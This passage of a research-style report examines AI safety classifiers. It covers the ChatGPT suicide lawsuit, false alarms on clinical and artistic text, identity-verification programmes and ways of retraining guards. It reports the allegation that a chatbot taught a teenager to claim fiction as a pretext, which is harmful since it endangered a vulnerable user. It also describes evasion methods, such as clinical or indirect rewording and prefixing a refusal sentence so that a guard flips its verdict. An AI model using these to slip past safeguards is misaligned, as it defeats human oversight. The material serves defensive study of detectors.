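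OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, arguing that the original complaint quoted his conversations selectively. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, a defence that Edelson called "disturbing".

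At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with similar lawsuits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over. On 4 August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That decision did not settle whether the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

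### Detection and the response to it

If the lawyers' figures are right, OpenAI's detector did detect the overall danger. Even at a 90% threshold, it would have flagged 23 messages from the same person. A company that wanted to identify users at risk could have acted on far fewer. The main allegation is therefore that OpenAI failed to act on what its detector had found.

Besides blocking, a company can direct a user to a crisis service, ask a person to review the conversation or alert a parent. OpenAI's defence relies on referrals to crisis services. After the family sued, the company announced controls that would let parents receive certain alerts about their children's use, as Claims Journal (2025) reported in a longer version of the Bloomberg story. An abrupt refusal might leave someone in a crisis without support, so choosing a response is harder here than for a request to make a weapon.

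There is also some evidence of missed detection. The lawyers allege that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged more generally that its safeguards sometimes failed because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", a statement quoted in Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Neither the alleged score nor OpenAI's statement shows that presenting a request as fiction lowered a risk score.

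The 377 flags don't give the detector's recall either, because the lawyers don't state how many messages it should have flagged. They cite OpenAI's claim that its moderation service can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but recall can be low even when accuracy is that high. If one message in 500 concerned self-harm, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

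The complaint's most important omission on the question of fiction is the detector's scores for the exchange about the character. It alleges that ChatGPT changed its answer after the user claimed to be writing fiction, but that concerns the chatbot's own refusals, and the detector may have flagged the exchange anyway. With the transcripts, OpenAI or an outside expert could score the exchange with and without that claim, keeping the rest of the conversation the same. A much lower score with the claim would point to a blind spot, while high scores in both versions would leave OpenAI's response as the problem.

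## Honest clinical, scholarly and artistic text

Many messages about suicide are not emergencies. One person may be sharing the number of a crisis line, another may wish not to exist, and a third may have chosen a date. If a detector scores all three messages alike, a company will respond too strongly to some of them. Therapists, scholars and artists also risk setting off false alarms, because they write about painful or dangerous subjects for good reasons.

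### Suicide risk on a four-level scale

In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested how well OpenAI's moderation API distinguishes degrees of suicide risk. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. One of the three, a psychiatrist, assigned each post a risk level corresponding to a clinical response.

| Level | Posts | Typical content | Response |
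|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 127 | Support for others, shared resources, no personal risk | Make resources available |
| Ideation | 54 | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, no plan | Safety planning and follow-up |
| Behavior | 123 | Thoughts of a method, access to means, urgency | Prompt evaluation, limits on access to means |
| Attempt | 212 | A recent attempt, a goodbye, immediate plans | Emergency care |

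The API returns scores instead of levels, so the researchers chose three cut-offs by hand to divide the range into four levels. In the better of two versions, the API scored an F1 of 0.860 for separating the two upper levels from the two lower ones. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four levels, was 0.395. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the psychiatrist's written definitions, scored 0.836 and 0.562 on the same two measures.

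The figure of 0.860 doesn't measure whether the API can find suicidal content, because every post came from the same forum. Even calling every post high-risk would give an F1 of 0.79, because the two upper levels contain 335 of the 516 posts.

The API's errors tended to exaggerate the risk. With these cut-offs, it placed 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level. A higher final cut-off would have reduced these errors, but the scores for neighbouring levels overlap so much that no cut-off separates them cleanly. On Indicator posts, which include offers of support, the API's F1 was about 0.4, compared with 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

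Krishnan and colleagues warn that exaggeration can lead to unwarranted emergency contacts or involuntary evaluation, and that people may then stop seeking help. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a standard that a yes-or-no flag hardly meets.

The API did worse on a second set of 405 clinician-written statements, each one sentence long. Its F1 for high risk fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 because it rated many lower-risk statements as high risk. This set has a different mix of risk levels and includes statements unrelated to self-harm, so this F1 isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. But the statements weren't unusually hard, since the language models scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily, while the API scored about 0.40.

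Reasoning before answering raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the short statements from 72% to 77% but lowered its macro F1 on the long, untidy Reddit posts from 0.562 to 0.435. Register may explain the opposite effects, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

The language models had an advantage in both tests. The psychiatrist who labelled the Reddit posts also wrote the scale and the models' instructions, so the models may have partly matched one clinician's habits. Two other psychiatrists labelled a sample of 20 posts, and the three raters never differed by more than one level. The experiment gives good evidence that a moderation score is a poor measure of severity, but it doesn't show that clinical definitions caused the improvement, because the models differ from the API in many other ways.

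### Real therapy conversations

Therapists discuss self-harm, abuse and violence as part of their work, so a sensitive detector could make a therapy chatbot unusable. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, looked for this problem in 258 transcripts of counselling sessions, of which an earlier study had rated 154 high quality and 104 low quality. Two of the researchers labelled the transcripts using OpenAI's harm categories. Both labelled the first 25, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.64, and then they divided the rest.

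Each detector scored each conversation five times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Mistral-7B, to recognise harmful replies by therapists. They report recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that a detector passes. The false positive rate follows from those two figures:

false positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy

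| Detector | Share flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28% | 34% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | – | 51% | 35% |

The first column must cover somewhat different items from the other two, because an overall share should lie between recall and the false positive rate. There may also have been very few harmful items, since the published recall figures match 3, 1, 12 and 18 catches out of 35.

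OpenAI's detector and ShieldGemma rarely interrupted ordinary therapy, but they also missed nearly all the harmful replies. Llama Guard 3 raised many false alarms, flagging harmless items about as often as harmful ones. About 90% of its flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance. Therapists make suggestions all the time, so the guard's policy explains these flags better than sensitivity to clinical language does. The fine-tuned model caught more harm, but it would interrupt about a third of harmless exchanges.

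### Quotation, criticism and art

Critics, historians and novelists often repeat offensive words without endorsing them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran web pages through three guard models and four filters for training data, and had two linguistics students review 500 sentences from those pages. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. The audited systems flagged text such as a line of music criticism about a Black singer's sexual lyrics and a comment on a drag queen in a work of fiction.

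The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 91.3% is not the share of false alarms in ordinary text. The larger audit suggests a cause of the false alarms. The verdicts of two guards, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, agreed moderately (kappa of about 0.5) with a simple blocklist of sexual words, which does not distinguish pornography from sex education.

A written rule that excludes quotation may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four language models one rule at a time. The rule on offensive wording excluded mild, joking or quoted uses. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations of this rule, but only 63% of its verdicts were correct, so most of its errors were false alarms. Under another rule, on harmful intent, it caught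 only 33% of the violations.

The "correct" verdicts came from thresholds applied to another model's ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, older systems show a similar pattern. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation APIs, in versions from around 2023, with more than five million queries. The APIs made two kinds of error that can result from relying on vocabulary: they flagged slurs reclaimed by minority groups and replies that opposed hate speech, and they missed hatred expressed without slurs.

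### The case for using register as evidence

False alarms on honest text are an argument for letting register affect the score. Doctors, patients and students write most clinical questions, so a clinical question is less likely to be harmful than a blunt demand. A detector that ignores register discards this useful information.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 clinically worded requests and 1 in 20 blunt ones are harmful. A detector notices a cue, such as a question about an undetectable dose, that is 50 times likelier in harmful requests than in harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a request with this cue is harmful:

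odds after seeing the cue = odds before × 50

The cue raises the odds that a clinically worded request is harmful from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%. For bluntly worded requests, the odds rise from 1:19 to 50:19, or about 72%. The table shows the same calculation for 100,000 requests of each kind, with the cue appearing in half of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Clinical | Blunt |
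|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 5,000 |
| Harmful requests with the cue | 50 | 2,500 |
| Harmless requests with the cue | 999 | 950 |
| Chance that a request with the cue is harmful | 5% | 72% |

If the detector flagged every request with the cue, it would flag about 20 harmless clinical requests for each harmful one. Among blunt requests, it would flag fewer than one harmless request for every two harmful ones.

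This argument also affects how to read the matched-pair test, which, unlike real traffic, contains equal numbers of harmful texts in each register. A detector that correctly uses real base rates will therefore catch fewer of the clinical versions, and a researcher may record that as a blind spot. On this view, recall is lower because the detector avoids flagging honest clinicians.

The argument justifies less leniency when the cue is stronger. If a text contains something 100,000 times more likely to appear in harmful requests than in harmless ones, such as a request for a complete procedure for making a weapon, the probability of harm is 99% even when the wording is clinical. Base rates therefore don't justify letting a detector pass an unmistakably dangerous text just because it sounds professional.

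The decision to flag also depends on how bad each kind of error is. With a 5% chance of harm, flagging is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss may be far less serious than that for a question about medication, but easily that serious for one about a pathogen. Anthropic could fully accept this reasoning and still have grounds to launch Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

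### When people choose their wording

The figure of 1 in 1,000 holds only while people with harmful aims keep using blunt wording. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 harmful blunt requests switch to clinical wording and still contain the cue at the same rate. The clinical group now contains 600 harmful requests, and the chance that a clinical request with the cue is harmful rises from 5% to 23%. If all 5,000 switch, the chance reaches 72%, as high as it was for blunt wording. A detector that uses the old base rate will still put it at 5%.

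Rewriting can also remove the cue, which makes the remaining harmful requests harder to find. This takes almost no effort, since a language model can do it, as Karne's experiment showed. Clinical wording therefore no longer separates honest users from dishonest ones, because it is no longer harder for dishonest users to produce.

People who plan ahead are the most likely to switch wording, and they may also be the most dangerous. Anthropic's explanation of its biology safeguards cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in such programmes wouldn't need to disguise their prose, because they already write like researchers. People who act on impulse may never try a second wording, so the old base rate could remain a fair guide to much everyday misuse. Even this is uncertain, because the lawyers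 in the Raine case allege that a chatbot itself taught a teenager to claim a creative purpose.

An operator could keep updating the base rate from its own traffic, but people who know the field would need to review a random sample of unflagged requests as well as the flagged ones. Otherwise, if the detector passes most harmful clinical requests, the operator's records will contain few of them and clinical wording will seem safe. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain one harmful request on average, so measuring a change in the rate would take a lot of expert work.

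### Exemptions in written policies

Companies also build leniency into their rules. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* allows exceptions based on "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations". YouTube, which Google owns, has a similar exception for videos. Google added the wording to its AI policy in December 2024. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains that the update did not change enforcement, which suggests that the company already had this discretion and was putting it in writing.

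Under that policy, Google "may" make an exception, so someone has to decide each case. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of medical models, instead includes the exemption in its definition of a harm. It prohibits sexually explicit material but adds that this "does not include content created for scientific, educational, documentary, or artistic purposes". An anatomical description written for students therefore falls outside the prohibition and needs no exception.

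A definition like this can pass into a detector in three steps:

1. The company writes the exemption into its rules.
2. People or language models label training texts under those rules and mark the exempt ones harmless.
3. The detector trains on the texts and labels, which usually record the verdict without the reason for it.

The exemption depends on why someone created a text, but the detector has only the words to go on. Suppose that 1,000 of its training texts are in a scholarly register and 990 of them are labeled "harmless". The detector can classify 99% of these texts correctly by learning that scholarly wording is safe. It then relies on register instead of purpose, which makes a harmful request in the same wording more likely to pass as harmless.

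Anthropic similarly used rules to create training data when it updated its biology classifier in August 2026. It added detailed exemptions for benign uses to the classifier's rules, asked internal and external experts for comments, and built new training data from the result. This doesn't mean the classifier learned a shortcut, and Anthropic checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use biology (research with both beneficial and dangerous applications). But the announcement includes a figure only for the reduction in diverted questions, not for recall on harmful requests that imitate research.

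A developer can weaken the shortcut by adding harmful examples in scholarly wording to the training data, but this can increase false alarms on honest text. Labelling is also more reliable when a rule refers to something visible in the text, such as whether it contains usable steps, rather than the author's purpose. However, real researchers sometimes need those steps.

### Verifying who is asking

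AI developers increasingly deal with this group by checking the user instead of relying on the wording. In 2025 Anthropic already let some manually vetted users work without its output classifiers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI expanded such arrangements into formal programmes for biology and computer security. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

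OpenAI began its security programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By April it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses legitimate security work less often and can help analyse compiled software without its source code. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) describes this as part of a wider move away from relying only on restrictions that apply to everyone.

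Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
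| Specialized | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for the Red Team tier can offer an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a catalogued software flaw. Smaller firms can instead show a year of business registration, certified testers and a sample of their work. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The accepted evidence is much harder to fake than a written claim that a request is for research.

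Approval relaxes the safeguards without removing them. Extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic normally keeps the data of approved users so it can look for misuse, and it acknowledges that its classifiers may still block permitted work.

Biology programmes focus on institutions and professionals. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations that can prove their identity and describe research consistent with their mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, clinical work and supervised teaching. Organisations must name someone to watch for insider threats and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life-sciences model, to selected institutions.

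*Expanding support for scientists* reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences programme it was developing with the US government. Anthropic's later Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards.

Verification strengthens the base-rate argument. If very few verified users have harmful aims, an operator can be lenient with them. An outsider can't join the group merely by changing a few words. Stolen accounts and dishonest employees remain a risk, which explains the rules on security and monitoring. The Japanese version of OpenAI's application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, acknowledges that the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse.

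Critics object that such checks slow down honest users more than attackers. Mark Lambert, product chief of the security company ArmorCode, told SecurityBrief, "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". His company has verified access and welcomed Anthropic's programme, so his complaint was mainly about earlier restrictions on defenders. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

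Verification also favours people with institutional ties and a public record of work. In a 2026 newsletter, AppSec Santa describes how Anthropic blocked a security researcher's work in the morning and approved the researcher's application within three hours. AppSec Santa considers the block correct but suspects that approval depends on published work and ties to a known organisation. A blog post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares the process to banks' identity checks on customers and points out that verification leaves no room for anonymous research on attack techniques.

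Honest organisations can fail for reasons unrelated to their intentions. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. In the same version, Anthropic promises more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

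Other critics worry that access is already too wide. When OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that people could use models trained on biological data to design dangerous pathogens. More than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on that data.

These programmes also leave out many of the people whom detectors wrongly flag. A novelist researching a poisoning has no professional body to vouch for the book, and a patient asking about an overdose risk has no institution to apply through, so whether they are flagged still depends on what they write.

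## Retraining a guard so that wording does not decide the verdict

A better grading instruction can help a chat model correctly judge text written by novelists and patients, but a guard with a built-in policy usually has to learn from new examples. Developers must choose those examples carefully, or the guard may learn another shortcut.

### How a style becomes a shortcut

A style that appears under only one label becomes a cue for that label. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found an extreme case in two large training sets for guard models, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. They counted how many of the answers to harmful requests were refusals and how many were labeled "harmful".

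| Type of answer | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

The answers that misled GPT-4o-mini opened with a refusal but were still harmful. WildGuardMix contains no such answers, and they make up 0.26% of the examples in GR-Train. Feng and colleagues link this scarcity to how developers build the data. They use safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, to write the harmless answers, and models without safety training to write the harmful ones.

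By Bayes' rule, seeing a style multiplies the odds of harm by the share of harmful texts that use it divided by the share of harmless texts that use it. In GR-Train, refusals make up 0.55% of the harmful answers and 87% of the harmless ones, so a refusal divides the odds of harm by about 158. In WildGuardMix, a refusal reduces the odds to zero. If a style is equally common in harmful and harmless texts, the ratio is 1 and the style gives no information about harm.

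*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on the safety training of reasoning models, suggests why models learn such cues early in training. They learn to recognize formatting and trigger words more easily than harmful intent. Once these cues have reduced the training error, there is little pressure to learn anything subtler.

To test whether guards had learned the cue, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. They tried three such sentences on each answer. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, had flagged only 67.4% of the answers as harmful before the change. At least one of the refusal sentences switched its verdict to harmless for 37.7% of all the answers, which is more than half of those it had flagged. Three sentences that expressed no refusal did the same for only 0.7%.

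Two guards trained on GR-Train lost 21.7% and 16.0% of the harmful answers in this way. Two others, trained on data from Aegis 2.0, lost about 5%, hardly more than with the control sentences. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 added harmless answers that do more than refuse, for example by offering other help or explaining the danger. The comparison suggests that these answers reduced the losses, but it does not prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models.

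Pairing training examples by topic doesn't prevent a guard from relying on wording. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes training judges on pairs of answers to the same request with opposite labels. In its worked safety example, the harmless answer is a refusal. A judge that saw only pairs like this could learn to look for refusals.

Feng and colleagues also tried a repair that leaves the guard's remaining weights unchanged. They searched for the internal components that the shortcut depended on and switched them off. In WildGuard, switching off 8.6% of the components reduced the share of harmful answers missed because of a refusal from 37.7% to 2.9%. Across seven guards, the average fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with almost no change in F1 on unaltered answers. But the search requires examples of the cue, so someone has to discover the shortcut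 first.

### Karne's retrained guards

Karne tried to remove the link between directness and the verdict by changing the training data. Karne used 450 of the 647 harmful requests for training and 197 for testing, keeping all three wordings of a request in the same set. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on several mixtures of data, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and averaged the results of three training runs per mixture. Karne then reset each retrained guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary WildChat messages.

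The first results column below gives recall on 105 test requests that Gemma answered in indirect wording. The next gives the false positive rate on 2,000 harmless messages in indirect wording. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The last column gives average recall on 24 outside sets of harmful requests, 21 of them from SORRY-Bench. Karne removed anything from these sets that closely resembled the training text.

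| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | False positives, harmless indirect text | False positives, XSTest | Recall, unseen test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Original wording, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
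| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Both in three wordings, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both in three wordings, plus harm-word requests and a KL penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Karne first retrained the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording and 1,350 ordinary WildChat messages. Recall on indirect requests rose from 24% to 42%, although only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect. The guard also began to flag 13.7% of XSTest. Words such as "kill" appeared in many harmful training examples and hardly any harmless ones, so the words themselves became a cue for harm.

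Replacing the original wordings in the training data with all three versions of each request raised recall to 98%. The guard now caught all 88 test requests that softer wording had unlocked. However, it also flagged 16.1% of harmless messages when they were worded indirectly, compared with under 1% of the same messages as people had written them. All the indirect text in the training data was labeled "unsafe", so the guard had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm.

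Karne then rewrote 450 harmless messages in the same three wordings and used them in place of the ordinary ones. False positives on indirect text fell to 1.1%, and recall stayed at 89%. Each level of directness now appeared equally often under both labels, so the ratio in Bayes' rule equaled 1.

Recall on the unseen test sets also fell, from 64% to 55%, with the largest drop on SORRY-Bench's persuasion sets, from 58% to 36%. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from the shortcut itself. A guard that flags all indirect text will catch many persuasive requests without recognising what they ask for, and every flag counts as correct on a test set that contains only harmful requests.

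Astroware AI made the same mistake with languages in an early design of its guard model, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Its developers translated only the harmful examples, so the guard treated non-Latin script as a sign of danger and rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. They fixed this by translating harmless examples as well.

### Why safe look-alikes made the guard worse

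When a guard flags too much, developers often add "hard negatives", safe examples that resemble harmful ones. OR-Bench is a large collection of such prompts, built to test whether models refuse too readily. Karne added 1,350 of these prompts to the mixture with the original wordings. Recall on indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%, below the guard's 24% before any retraining, and the guard caught none of the prompts in the persuasion sets.

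The mix of training data explains the collapse. OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labelled safe. They made up half of the harmless examples, while only about 2% of the harmful examples were indirect. If every OR-Bench prompt counts as indirect and none of the ordinary messages do, indirect wording lowers the odds that a prompt is harmful by a factor of about 23. The guard therefore learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety, even though persuasive attacks are worded the same way.

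The OR-Bench prompts didn't fix the original problem either, since the guard still flagged 9.6% of XSTest. XSTest uses alarming words in direct questions, while OR-Bench's questions are indirect, so the guard could learn to allow them without learning that a blunt word can be harmless.

Adding OR-Bench to the mixture with both harmful and harmless requests in three wordings lowered recall on the unseen test sets from 55% to 44%, the same as before retraining. On the persuasion sets, recall fell from 36% to 4%. This damage was easier to overlook because recall on Karne's own indirect requests stayed high, at 91%, so a developer who tested only on requests from the training sources would not have seen it.

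*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar failure to generalise in detectors for prompt injection, which is text meant to override an AI system's instructions. Adding 419 safe prompts with security vocabulary to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the researchers' own test prompts, but most false alarms on text from outside sources remained.

### Harm words and the KL penalty

To reduce false alarms on XSTest, Karne gathered 450 safe requests that contained a harm word and rewrote those in three wordings too. Harm words then appeared under the label "safe" at every level of directness.

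Using these requests as the only harmless examples didn't work. False positives on XSTest fell to 0.3%, but the training data no longer included ordinary harmless text, and the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary messages a score near 1. Flagging only 1% of them required raising the threshold to 0.9995, which cut recall on indirect requests to 40%. Training on both kinds of harmless request brought recall back to 90%, with a false positive rate of 6.8% on XSTest. More than tripling the number of harm-word requests brought no further improvement.

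Karne's last version added a KL penalty, a training term that charges the guard for moving away from its original behaviour. (Karne calls it a distillation term.) For each harmless example, the quantity that training minimises is

−log p + w × Σ sₖ × log(sₖ / tₖ)

Here p is the probability that the guard gives to the correct verdict, sₖ is its probability for verdict k (safe, unsafe or controversial), and tₖ is the original guard's probability for the same verdict. The weight w was 1. Suppose the original guard gave a harmless message a 2% chance of being unsafe and no chance of being controversial. The penalty is about 0.02 if the retrained guard raises the 2% to 5%, and about 0.58 if it raises the 2% to 30%. Harmful examples carry no penalty, so their scores can rise freely.

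With the penalty, false positives on XSTest fell to 4.8%, about half the rate before Karne added the harm-word requests. The difference is about 12 of 250 prompts, and the confidence intervals overlap. Recall on indirect requests hardly changed. Recall fell from 36% to 23% on the persuasion sets and rose from 69% to 74% on three sets of jailbreaks and real toxic chats. The guard still flagged far more than the 0.4% of harmless prompts with harm words that it had flagged before retraining.

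### Retraining compared with a looser threshold

Accepting more false alarms is a simpler way to catch more harm. Karne also measured each guard at other limits, so readers can compare the two approaches.

| Guard and limit on ordinary messages | Recall, answered indirect requests | False positives, XSTest | Recall, unseen test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1% | 24% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original, 2% | 45% | 1.6% | 53% |
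| Original, 10% | 68% | 11.2% | 65% |
| Retrained with KL penalty, 1% | 88% | 4.8% | 52% |
| Retrained with KL penalty, 2% | 90% | 8.6% | 60% |

Retraining helped most on Karne's own requests. The retrained guard caught more of these requests when allowed to flag 1% of ordinary messages than the original guard did when allowed to flag 10%. The gain was smaller on the unseen test sets, where the retrained guard caught seven or eight percentage points more at equal limits. On those sets, the original guard at a 2% limit matched the retrained guard at 1%, and it raised a third as many false alarms on XSTest.

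Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since Karne's test requests came from the same three sources as the training requests and the same model reworded both. Results on the unseen sets better indicate how much an operator would gain against unfamiliar attacks.

### Other guards, probes and conversations

The evidence is limited because Karne used only one language model, Gemma, to determine which requests counted as answered, and every request was a single message in English.

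Karne repeated the main steps with a second guard, Llama Guard 3, and found the same pattern, but stronger. Training on harmful requests in three wordings raised recall on indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but the guard also flagged 38% of harmless indirect text. Adding the harmless rewrites cut these false positives to 1.3% and lowered recall to 91%. False positives on XSTest were much higher than for Qwen3Guard, at 30% without the harm-word requests and the KL penalty and 13% with them.

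Karne did not retrain any activation probes, and the evidence on retraining them is mixed. Mishra and colleagues built four versions of Latent Guard, each from a different set of examples. One missed 39% of disguised harmful prompts and flagged 43% of disguised harmless ones, while another missed 22% but flagged 67%. Changing the examples mostly reduced either missed harmful prompts or false alarms while increasing the other. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector inside a language model wrongly flagged 78% of harmless prompts when they came in a jailbreak template. After training on harmless prompts in the same template, it flagged none of them and still caught every harmful one. However, a single fixed template is much easier to learn than a register.

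The approach may extend beyond single messages. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented 1,000 harmful and harmless cases in several formats, including a request, an answer, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. They retrained a small version of Qwen3Guard to give the same verdict on every format of a case. On three tests with unfamiliar formats or policies, its F1 rose by an average of 45 points, with almost no loss on ordinary requests and answers. The experiment varied format rather than wording, so a guard could do well on these tests and still treat clinical language as safe.

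### Consistency without labels

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tried to stop wording from affecting guards' scores, without using labels. They had a language model paraphrase each answer several times, then trained the guard to move its scores for all versions towards a shared target.

Retraining a guard with the average score as the target made its verdicts more consistent, but largely because the guard moved everything towards "safe", and accuracy fell. The researchers then used a more cautious target, usually below the middle of the safety scores. Across six guards, the cautious target reduced the number of answers whose verdict changed under paraphrase, and it improved accuracy in five of them.

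They also tested styles not used in training, including legalese, the closest to professional writing. After retraining, the share of answers with at least one paraphrase that changed the verdict fell from 58% to 37% among those Llama Guard 3 had confidently called unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% among those it had confidently called safe. The published rates combine legalese with Shakespearean, melodramatic and pirate speech, so they don't show how well the method works on legal language.

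Training a guard only for consistency can't correct it when it is wrong about every version of a text. Karne's method uses labels to move the guard's verdict on the indirect version of a harmful request towards the correct one, so it depends more on the labels being right.

### Applying the recipe to clinical, scholarly and narrative text

Karne recommends that operators rewrite both harmful and harmless requests from their own traffic at the levels of directness they see there. An operator worried about register could adapt the method as follows:

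1. Collect harmful requests, along with harmless ones from clinicians, scholars, novelists and ordinary users.
2. Write every request in plain, clinical, scholarly and narrative wording, and have people who know the field confirm that it still asks for the same thing.
3. Train the guard on all the versions with their original labels. Include ordinary messages and safe text with harm words, and add a KL penalty on the harmless examples.
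4. Measure recall and false positives separately for each register, using text from other sources.

No experiment has tested this full procedure. Karne's averages don't separate fiction, pretexts or technical terms from other wording, and ExpGuard's specialist training data lacked plainly worded versions of the same requests.

Some of the material for clinical text already exists. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) pairs 1,800 harmful medical requests with legitimate clinical ones about the same condition. One model wrote both sides, and their average lengths differ by less than one character. A guard can't tell the harmful requests from the legitimate ones by topic, length or register, but it would also need plainly worded versions of both to learn that the verdict should stay the same across registers. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) could serve as a test, since it includes harmful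 medical queries at several levels of disguise and harmless clinical ones. A small version of Llama Guard 3 already blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, which leaves little room for recall to improve. It also blocked 6.4% of the harmless ones, so a reduction in false alarms would be easier to see.

A scholarly rewrite may change a text's correct label if it adds a claimed purpose. For example, if a policy permits text meant for teaching, a rewrite that says the text is for a course may be permitted even though the original was not. Training on that rewrite with the original label would teach the guard to ignore an exemption that the operator wants to keep. Operators could avoid this by varying only vocabulary and tone, or by deciding beforehand that no claimed purpose can excuse certain content.

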